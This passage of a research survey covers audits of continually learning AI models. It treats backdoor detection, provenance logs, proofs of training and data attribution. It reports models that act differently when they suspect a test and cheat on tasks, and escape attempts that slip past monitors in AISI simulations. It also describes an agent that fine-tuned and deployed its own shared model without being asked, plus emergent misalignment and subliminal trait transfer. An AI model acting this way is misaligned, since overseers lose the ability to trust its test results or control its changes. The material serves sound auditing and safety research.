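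The researchers gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at naming the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at naming specific details.

The method would probably work less well for auditing merged learning than it did in these experiments. Each altered model had trained on a single narrow subject, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Feedback pooled from thousands of users is already a mixture, so finding no trace would be weak evidence that nothing had changed, though a strong trace would still be informative.

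Watching the inputs may be a more promising way to detect backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method called Watch the Weights, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer and flags any input that activates them unusually strongly. Auditors don't have to guess the trigger in advance, because the method flags it when someone uses it. According to the paper, results for this method can't be compared with those for activation differences, because researchers tested Watch the Weights on individual inputs with triggers and activation differences on whole models without triggers.

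A model's activations can also change when users ask about different things. If people start asking about a new programming library, activations will look different even if the weights are identical. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate this effect from changes in the model. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, on the old model with the old data. They then continue training it with only the data changed or only the model changed, before changing both. A feature that shifts when only the model changes is more likely to come from the model's further training.

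### Tests that leak into the training

Oxford AIGI itself points out that a model that learns from every interaction also learns from constant testing, and may become good at passing the tests without becoming safer.

An auditor can keep the model from learning directly from the tests. In the sandbox that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, learning stops while the tests run. With pooled feedback or federated learning, this is even simpler because the auditor can test a saved checkpoint on a separate machine and send nothing back to the shared model.

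Even when the model's learning is paused, the developer can still learn from the test results. Suppose a test catches a certain fault nine times out of ten. If a developer keeps adjusting the model without removing the fault and tests ten versions independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This process selects for a model that passes, even though no test question has entered the training data. The usual remedy is a second set of questions that the developer never sees, with new ones added regularly. The auditor also needs to know how many versions failed before the one proposed for release.

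### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them is harder to deal with. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties overseers rely on are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

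A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring whether the model acted on it, by using interpretability tools to look for internal signs that test awareness had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed these signs, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

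*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would fear. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A wrong explanation shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

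A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits that pattern. It used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% but made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

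Cheating fell by 23 points from one version to the next without the line, and by 46 points with it. An auditor comparing these checkpoints with prompts that sounded like a benchmark would therefore have reported twice the improvement. This happened because the newer model responded to the test differently from the older one. A constant bias would largely have cancelled out in the comparison.

One response is to rely more on real use. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and production. Live traffic also provides enough samples, since at Tab's volume 30,000 requests arrive in under seven seconds. But a person or an automated monitor still has to judge which of them went wrong, and by then the faulty checkpoint is already serving users. Monitors can also miss failures. In AISI's most weakly protected simulation, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting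 off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and the monitor had access only to its actions, not its reasoning.

The other response is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. An auditor of a model that keeps learning would need that access for at least two checkpoints, the current one and the last one anybody examined properly.

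## What records make a change traceable?

Suppose an auditor compares two checkpoints and finds that the newer one refuses fewer dangerous requests. To learn why, the auditor needs the newer checkpoint's provenance, the record of which data, contributions and training steps produced it. The developer has to collect most of this during the update, because nobody can recover a discarded batch of feedback from the model that learned from it.

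### What to save

To reconstruct an update, an investigator needs:

- the parent checkpoint and its optimizer state (running averages of past adjustments, which many training programs use to set the next one)
- every contribution or batch of data, including anything the program filtered out
- who sent each contribution, and which checkpoint their copy was running
- the version of the training code and, for pooled feedback, of the reward
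- the random seeds, from which a program generates its random choices, and the order of the data
- the merge rule and the λ for each contribution
- the test results, including those of versions that failed
- who started the update and who approved its release

The last two don't affect the weights, but they help explain how a faulty update reached users.

```
checkpoint 41 ──► copies A, B, C in use ──► contributions ──┐
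      │                                                     │
      └──────────── weights and optimizer state ────────────┤
      reward, code, seeds, merge rule and λs ───────────────┤

▼
                   release ◄── approval ◄── tests ◄── checkpoint 42
```

Checkpoint 41 influences checkpoint 42 because training starts from its weights and because the copies were running it when they produced their contributions. In the three-copy example, A's update of −1 can't be interpreted without knowing that w was 2 at the time. If robots in a fleet update at different moments, a single batch can contain contributions from several checkpoints, so each contribution needs its own link to the checkpoint it came from.

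Cursor's work on Composer illustrates why the records should include the filtered data and the reward version. Cursor had discarded the broken tool calls, and both fixes that Jackson and colleagues describe changed the scoring. The same user feedback could therefore produce a different update before and after each fix.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash helps to show that nobody has altered a record. It is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes, that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer can chain log entries together by including the previous hash in each new one:

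hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, record t)

Editing record 10 changes h₁₀ and every hash after it. The log's owner could still hide the edit by recomputing the whole chain, so an outsider needs to hold a recent hash. The log is then effectively append-only, meaning the owner can add entries but can't change old ones without being detected.

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a secret key. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool that signs models of any format or size. Users can then check whether the supposed signer signed a model, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Signing protects against tampering after training, but a developer can still sign a poisoned model, and the signature will be valid.

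A signed file also doesn't prove that a company's servers are running it. In a 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signed statements that would tie a key to a particular running copy. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard.

Developers can sign records of training too. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training jobs engineers submit. It hashes the dataset, the model and the test metrics, then signs the resulting list, so the engineers don't write their own record. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images.

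Even a complete log can describe training that never took place. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger with a hash chain running from the initial weights to the final ones. An auditor checks the hash of the data, the chain, the initial and final weights, and the consistency of the reported results. According to the paper, passing all these checks does not prove that the developer carried out the training correctly. A developer could train on additional data and leave it out of the ledger.

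### Why a rerun may not match

An auditor can repeat some of the training and compare the weights, but on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, even a rerun that follows the same steps can give slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

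A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel lanes. Some programs add the partial results in whatever order they arrive, so the order can change between runs (*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, 2026). A single device usually gives the same result each time, but two types of GPU may give different results because their software can choose different methods for the same calculation (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026).

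Saving the random seed is not enough to reproduce a training run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences from the same seed. Changing the number of machines can also change the order in which the model sees its data.

Training can amplify tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a very different final model. A mismatch after a long rerun is therefore poor evidence that someone falsified the record. Rerunning one step from a saved checkpoint is a much better test because rounding differences have little time to grow.

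The merge is easier to repeat than the training. If a federated server keeps every update and always adds them in the same order with the same rounding, it can reproduce the weighted sum exactly. Repeating the training on the phones would require the users' data.

Developers can make the rest of training repeatable too, but doing so makes it less efficient. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that one set of GPU programs, rewritten to fix the order of addition, lost about 20% of its speed at multiplying matrices. It also reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. The company Gensyn achieved identical results across different kinds of hardware for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, but training cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software.

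### Proofs of training

Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, requires the trainer to log checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier reruns some of the logged training and compares the results. Honest reruns differ slightly, so the verifier has to accept results within some tolerance, and a dishonest trainer can try to produce false logs that fall within it. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers showed how to construct logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires.

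Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, relies on the fact that language models briefly memorise what they have just seen. If a checkpoint predicts the declared recent batches unusually well, it probably trained on them. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method is much worse at showing that the model trained on nothing else. This gap is serious because a few extra examples can be enough to install a backdoor. In tests reported in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), both methods also failed in at least one setting against an attacker who adapted to them.

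Su and colleagues' own method measures the rounding differences beforehand. They run the early part of a job on several kinds of GPU and record how much the gradients, the adjustments computed at each step, vary from one kind to another. During an audit, they treat any larger difference as cheating. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and under fixed training settings the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. The audits added 14.3% to the computation. The method doesn't cover direct attacks on the optimizer state or deviations within the measured limit.

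Liu and Sharma's system writes a signed hash chain as the model trains. Each entry links the data to compact summaries of the weights before and after an update, and the system reruns a random sample of updates. For a model with two billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times the memory. An auditor can also check that a particular example was absent from the training, which would help test a developer's claim to have retrained without a certain contributor. The system's faster form depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer.

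When training is exactly repeatable, auditors can check a rerun without allowing any margin for error. For OPEN-1B, Gensyn published the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Outsiders can rerun a step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check different steps.

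Random checks can easily miss a single bad update. If each update has a 1% chance of a rerun and a cheat falsifies k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

An auditor who checks a random 1% of updates has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 altered updates, but only a 1% chance of catching an alteration confined to one update. Liu and Sharma detected harmful amounts of altered data almost every time while checking 1% of updates, but they had spread the alterations evenly over the run. In a merged model, a whole poisoned contribution may arrive in a single update. A developer that saves all the contributions and merges them once a day could avoid relying on a sample by repeating every merge.

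Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the rerun. The trainer would publish a mathematical proof that the stated procedure produced the weights, without revealing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit, which would also let auditors request the result of a chosen calculation on the hidden data and weights. The main obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with ten million weights. Gboard's biggest models are that size, but the system is too slow for a large language model.

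All of these methods check whether the developer trained the model as declared. Composer's two faults could have passed all of them, since Cursor's reward program ran as written, as far as anyone knows. A proof of training also can't establish where the data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls such verification "hollow without credible claims about the data". With merged learning, those claims include the contributors' identities, and valid signatures from two accounts don't show that the accounts belong to different people.

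### What it costs to keep everything

The following figures are an illustration with round numbers, not any company's actual costs. For a model with a billion weights at 2 bytes each, a full update takes 2 GB. With 100 contributors and 1,000 rounds, the totals are:

| What the developer keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| Every contributor's full update | 200 TB |
| Every contributor's update as a 20 MB adapter | 2 TB |
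| Only the merged checkpoint from each round | 2 TB |
| Only a 32-byte hash of each update | 3.2 MB |

Storing 200 TB costs only $4,000 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. A small model can require more storage than that if it has enough contributors. The federated Japanese keyboard model received close to 20 million contributions, which would fill about 400 TB at 20 MB each (ten million weights at 2 bytes).

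A checkpoint every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. At 2 GB each, they need 3.5 TB, and for a model with a trillion weights they need 3,500 TB. Including optimizer state with two 4-byte numbers per weight would increase each 2 GB checkpoint to 10 GB. User feedback takes less space than the trillion-weight model's checkpoints because it is mostly text. Five billion tokens per cycle at 4 bytes each would come to 35 TB a year.

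A developer can save less and recompute the rest. Su and colleagues kept evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step, which cut storage by a factor of 1,996 on one model. But an auditor then has to rerun more steps at a time, which gives rounding differences more time to grow.

Keeping only hashes takes even less storage, but the developer then can't recover an old update unless the contributor supplies it again, when the hash can confirm the match. Someone who sent a poisoned update has little reason to keep a copy. Privacy protections may also prevent the server from seeing individual updates at all, and the law may dictate how long a company keeps its logs.

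### When the records are missing

Developers who share models on Hugging Face can name the parent model they started from, but nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models there have no parent listed. When none is listed, an investigator has to infer the lineage from the models themselves.

Comparing two models' weights, if they are available, works well for telling whether the models are related. Separately trained models start from different random weights, and fine-tuning usually leaves a model recognisably similar to its parent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared 21 models in 210 pairs and correctly flagged all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after starting from its parent's weights.

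Zhu and colleagues' first test gives an exact probability of seeing so much similarity by chance. But anyone can defeat it by shuffling the network's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the output. Their second test matches up the units before comparing them, so it still works after shuffling, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identifies a model's parent by sampling 100 to 300 MB of the model's weights instead of downloading the whole file. In their test, it found the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong candidates. By the 3 / n rule, which also applies to safety tests with no failures, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

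The same approach can partly reconstruct a merge. Most merging methods are close to a weighted sum, so the sampled weights of the merged model are the same weighted sum of its parents' samples. Suppose two parents differ from the base model by 6 and 2 at one position, and by 1 and 3 at another. If the merged model differs from it by 4 and 2, then

6λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 4 and λ₁ + 3λ₂ = 2

which gives λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5. A real model supplies far more equations than there are unknowns. The investigator still needs the parent models, and further training after the merge would blur the answer.

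Error rates are higher when auditors have access only to a model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of models random prompts and checked whether their next tokens agreed more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the relationships they flagged were real, and they found 80–90% of the derived models. They evaluated the method mainly on models whose developers weren't trying to evade it.

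Telling which of two related models came first is harder still. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training text, and models derived from it partly inherit this. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to reconstruct 25 small family trees. Its main method picked the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with only similar ones. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. The study excluded merged models, which have more than one parent.

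Tests on the weights also miss models that were trained to imitate another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent because it inherits no weights, but it can still acquire the other model's unwanted behavior. For a product like Composer, investigators already know that each checkpoint descends from an earlier one. They want to know which batch of feedback caused a fault, and none of these tests can identify it.

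### Who started the update?

A record of the data and code can leave out the reason for a change to the model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes experiments in which a coding agent retrained a shared model without being asked.

The same open-weight model ran both the agent and an application that the agent maintained. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the application handle user queries correctly. They didn't mention training. The agent identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which would also run future copies of the agent.

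Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. The researchers also showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source, and that retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. Either change affected every service that used the model. The researchers gave the agent everything it needed to replace the model, so the experiments show that this can happen but don't measure how often it happens in companies.

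The hashes and signatures for such an update could all be valid, and the agent's account could have permission to train and deploy models. Irregular is concerned that each action can be legitimate on its own even if nobody authorised the combination. The log should therefore identify the person or agent that started the update and their task. If it was an agent, the log should also include the checkpoint it was running. Permission to train and permission to release should be recorded in separate entries, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit either.

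## Which experience caused the change?

Complete records show what went into an update, but not which part of it caused a particular behaviour. Each of Composer's updates draws on billions of tokens, too many for anyone to read. Researchers call the search for the responsible items attribution. They usually define cause counterfactually: an item caused a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would have been different if the developer had left that item out of training.

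This can give a very different answer from the log. In the three-copy example, w reached 3.5 after three rounds. If copy A had never taken part, the server would have averaged only B's and C's updates, and w would have been 3, 4.5 and 5.25 after the three rounds.

| Copy | How far its logged updates moved w | How much its presence changed the final w |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.83 | −1.75 |
| B | −0.83 | −1.75 |
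| C | +5.17 | +3.5 |

The logged moves add up to the total change of 3.5, but the counterfactual effects add up to zero, so those effects aren't shares of the total. They also depend on how the imagined training is set up. If the server had kept dividing by three after A left, w would have ended at 4.22, and A's effect would have been only −0.72. An investigator therefore has to say exactly what would have replaced the missing contribution.

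### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure such an effect is to go back to the earlier checkpoint, train again without the item and compare the two models. The trouble is that every item needs its own run. If an update takes one hour and uses 100,000 sessions, testing each session would take more than 11 years. (A shared text memory is much easier to test, since someone can delete one note and ask the question again.)

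Retraining can take a lot of compute, even when researchers do it only to check a faster method. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Randomness causes a second problem, because one session may change a model less than rerunning the training on identical data does. Averaging over many runs shows how the session affects a typical model trained this way, but Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that people often want to know how it affected one specific model. They measure this by holding everything else fixed, including the starting weights and the order of the data. An investigator can do the same only if the developer kept the random seeds and can repeat the training closely.

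### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the effect of leaving an item out without retraining. It starts from the loss, L, a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. For a training item z and a test example z′ that shows the behaviour under investigation, the estimate is:

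change in L(z′) after removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- n is the number of training items.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training item. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
- ∇L(z′) is the same thing for the test example. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.
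- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is large in directions where they hold the weights loosely and one item can move them further.

The investigator can replace the single test answer with any measure of behaviour that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the total loss on a set of examples (*Concept Influence*, 2026). For Composer's second fault, that set could contain needless clarifying questions.

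The estimate works for small changes to the training data, but removing one copy in three is too large a change, as the one-weight model shows. Suppose the copies train until w settles at 4, and each copy's loss is half the squared distance from w to its target. C's gradient is then 4 − 12 = −8, and H is 1. The same method applied to w itself predicts that removing C would change w by −8/3, from 4 to 1.33. In fact w would fall to 0. If 999 copies had a target of 0 and one had a target of 12, the prediction would be off by only 0.1%.

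It also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and that the loss curves upward in every direction around that point. Simple statistical models can meet both conditions, but large neural networks generally don't. The size of H is another obstacle, because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Koh and Liang avoided writing out H by estimating only its product with a gradient. They tested the predictions on a simple digit classifier trained on 55,000 images. For each of the 500 most influential images, they removed the image and retrained, and the results closely matched the predictions.

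### Gradient tracing

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method called TracIn that avoids the Hessian. Whenever training uses an item, the loss on the test example rises or falls a little, and TracIn adds up these changes. Doing this at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

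score(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

Here wᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ is the size of the training steps around it. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that improves the model on z also improves it on z′, and the score goes up. The formula assumes small steps and plain gradient descent, so other training programs need a modified version. It requires computing one gradient per item per checkpoint.

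Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabelling 10% of a set of training images. More than 80% of the mislabelled images appeared in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions and one other method. This shows that TracIn can find bad data, but not that its scores predict what would happen if the data were removed from training. Like the first column of the table above, TracIn counts an item's direct effect on the model and leaves out how that effect changed all later updates.

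### Testing the estimates against real retraining

Researchers now usually test attribution with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They remove a random portion of the data, often 1%, retrain the model, and measure its behaviour. They repeat this with many random portions, then check whether the attribution method ranked the results correctly. A score of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

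Older methods do poorly on this test with language models. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, two of the most successful earlier methods did no better than guessing, while their own method, MAGIC, scored 0.97.

MAGIC computes a metagradient, the rate at which the final behaviour would change if training gave each item slightly more or less weight. It first trains the model normally, then works backwards through the run one step at a time. At each step, it calculates how the items in that step and the model's state before it affected the final result. It therefore counts indirect effects, such as A's reaction to C's first update.

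Each metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as the training, and covers one measure of behaviour. An investigator interested in a single habit can average a measure of it over many prompts, and then needs only one metagradient. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that this metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. The predictions get less accurate as the subset grows, noticeably so when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. The training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard set-ups need modification to do this.

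Long runs are a harder problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic. On a full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which multiplies to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave usable numbers but poor predictions, with LDS values of 0.17 and 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps, the larger model's LDS values were 0.86 to 0.99.

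This is fairly encouraging for products like Composer, where each update starts from a saved checkpoint and an investigator may only need to explain that one update. It's less encouraging for a fault that built up over dozens of updates. In a model with 86 million weights, one window of 400 steps had an LDS of −0.08, although its training batches were also smaller.

Lee and colleagues also found that the rankings of individual blocks of text didn't carry over to runs with a different seed, batch size or optimizer, with correlations never above 0.09. Patterns for whole kinds of data did carry over. When they removed all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The claim that worked examples taught a skill may therefore hold for any similar model, even if the claim that a particular block taught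 it may be true only of one run.

*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a high score can also mislead, since the training example may just share some other feature with the test example. If all the needless questions in an investigator's test set concern Python programs, sessions might rank highest simply because they are about Python.

Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A developer, for example, might want to blame a customer rather than its own reward rule. Auditors could reduce the risk by choosing the method before they see any results.

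### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Composer learns from rewards, but most tests of attribution use ordinary training on fixed examples. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested several existing attribution methods on a model with 1.5 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning, and they performed poorly.

Nautiyal planted a habit with a known cause. After a warm-up on ten examples, the training program gave a bonus to some of the attempts in which the model answered the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the rewarded attempts cut the rate of the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing, so the rewarded attempts were a real cause of the habit.

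The attribution methods were four to five times better than chance at ranking training steps that contained rewarded attempts above the others. Ranking steps by gradient size alone worked about as well, even though gradient size contains no information about the habit. The bonus made rewards vary more between attempts, and this kind of training updates the model only when rewards vary, so the methods were mostly separating steps that changed the model from steps that didn't.

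Finding individual attempts was harder still. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one method scored 0.624 on one set of attempts from a model and 0.526 on a second set from the same model. Nautiyal had to generate new attempts for this test because the training logs held only hashes of the original text. However, in all three runs, the gradient of the nonsense word alone, rather than of the whole answer, pointed in the direction of the habit. Attribution by individual words may therefore work better, though so far the evidence comes from one small model and one nonsense word.

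A planted habit is also easy to trace, because its cause is concentrated in a few attempts. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study in which Blank and colleagues found that the causes of sycophancy were spread throughout the preference data, so filtering them out would have meant discarding much of it. That fits OpenAI's account of April 2025, in which the thumbs-up data probably contributed as a whole.

### When no single session matters

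Suppose a model needs at least 100 sessions to learn a habit, and it learned the habit from 150. If the developer removes any one of them, 149 remain and the model still learns the habit. By the leave-one-out definition, then, none of the 150 sessions caused it. Removing 50 makes no difference either, but removing 51 leaves 99, which is too few for the model to learn the habit.

Most fast estimates can't represent this. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that an influence function's estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. The same sum can give a score for everything one contributor sent. Here the sum would be zero, because the estimate for each of the 150 members is zero. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that for a threshold rule of this kind, the effect of a group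 can be exponentially larger than the sum of its members' effects.

The three-copy example has the same problem in a milder form. Removing A raises the final w by 1.75, and so does removing B. Removing both leaves only C and raises w by 7, to 10.5. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) calls this joint influence, and also describes masked influence, in which an item looks unimportant until others are gone. Removing the items with the highest individual scores can therefore miss the group that matters most, a failure that *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines in detail. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) improved the estimates by adding a term for how items interact, but showed the improvement only for linear models.

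The usual random checks don't help much. Removing a random 1% of the data would take out only one or two of the 150 sessions, and the model would still learn the habit in every rerun. Larger removals are more informative. If each session has a two-thirds chance of being kept in a rerun, about 100 of the 150 remain, and the model learns the habit roughly half the time. A single session determines whether it does in about 7% of reruns. An investigator would need nearly 2,000 reruns to detect an effect of that size for one session, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success.

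Guessing what the sessions have in common and removing them all at once takes much less compute. One rerun without the 150 sessions would show whether they caused the change, but somebody would first have to think of the right group. OpenAI narrowed the search in its goblin investigation in a similar way, by noticing that one personality produced most of the mentions.

Gradient tracing has an advantage when several training examples are near-copies. Pruthi and colleagues note that deleting one of them probably has no effect, even though together they matter, while TracIn can credit each copy for the changes it caused during training. TracIn can therefore identify all the copies as possible causes, but it won't show how many the developer must remove.

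Real habits usually strengthen gradually instead of appearing suddenly at the hundredth session. So each session has some effect, but that effect may be too small to distinguish from the randomness of training.

### Emergent misalignment

Investigators may not be able to find the cause by searching the data for examples of the bad behaviour, because there may be none. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment or explanation. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to recommend violence and assert that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code.

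It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

They then trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. The broad misbehaviour didn't appear. The models seem to have learned from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from the code, so a filter that checked only the code couldn't distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

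Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether attribution could find the examples responsible. They trained OLMo 3 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broader set of questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained 12 times for each:

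| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores therefore contained information that the classifier's ratings did not. They worked best on the model that produced them.

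Five percentage points is not much, though, for an overseer who wants to remove the fault. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The bad advice was highly redundant, much like the 150 sessions, and attribution could rank the examples without finding a small group whose removal would fix the fault.

Merging might make this worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the broad misbehaviour. Copies that do different jobs could spread bad data in the same way, with each copy supplying too little to attract attention.

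### Subliminal learning

An expert could at least see that something was wrong with the insecure-code data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that appear unrelated to that trait, which they call subliminal learning (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*).

Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls had no comparable effect.

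The same thing happened with misalignment. This time the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model trained to write insecure code, and the researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the training data were correct solutions to school mathematics problems, with anything suspicious filtered out, the rate was about 8%.

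Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the traits in the filtered data by reading the most common answers, asking a language model to look for the traits, or showing the data to a model without training on it.

The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, or closely matched ones. For a small first step of training, the reason is fairly simple. Suppose fine-tuning moved the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ. Its answer to some input then changes by about JΔ, where J describes how the answer depends on each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to copy that answer will, if its loss is the squared error, move its own weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two movements is

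Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways. If the student starts from other weights, its J is different and the guarantee disappears.

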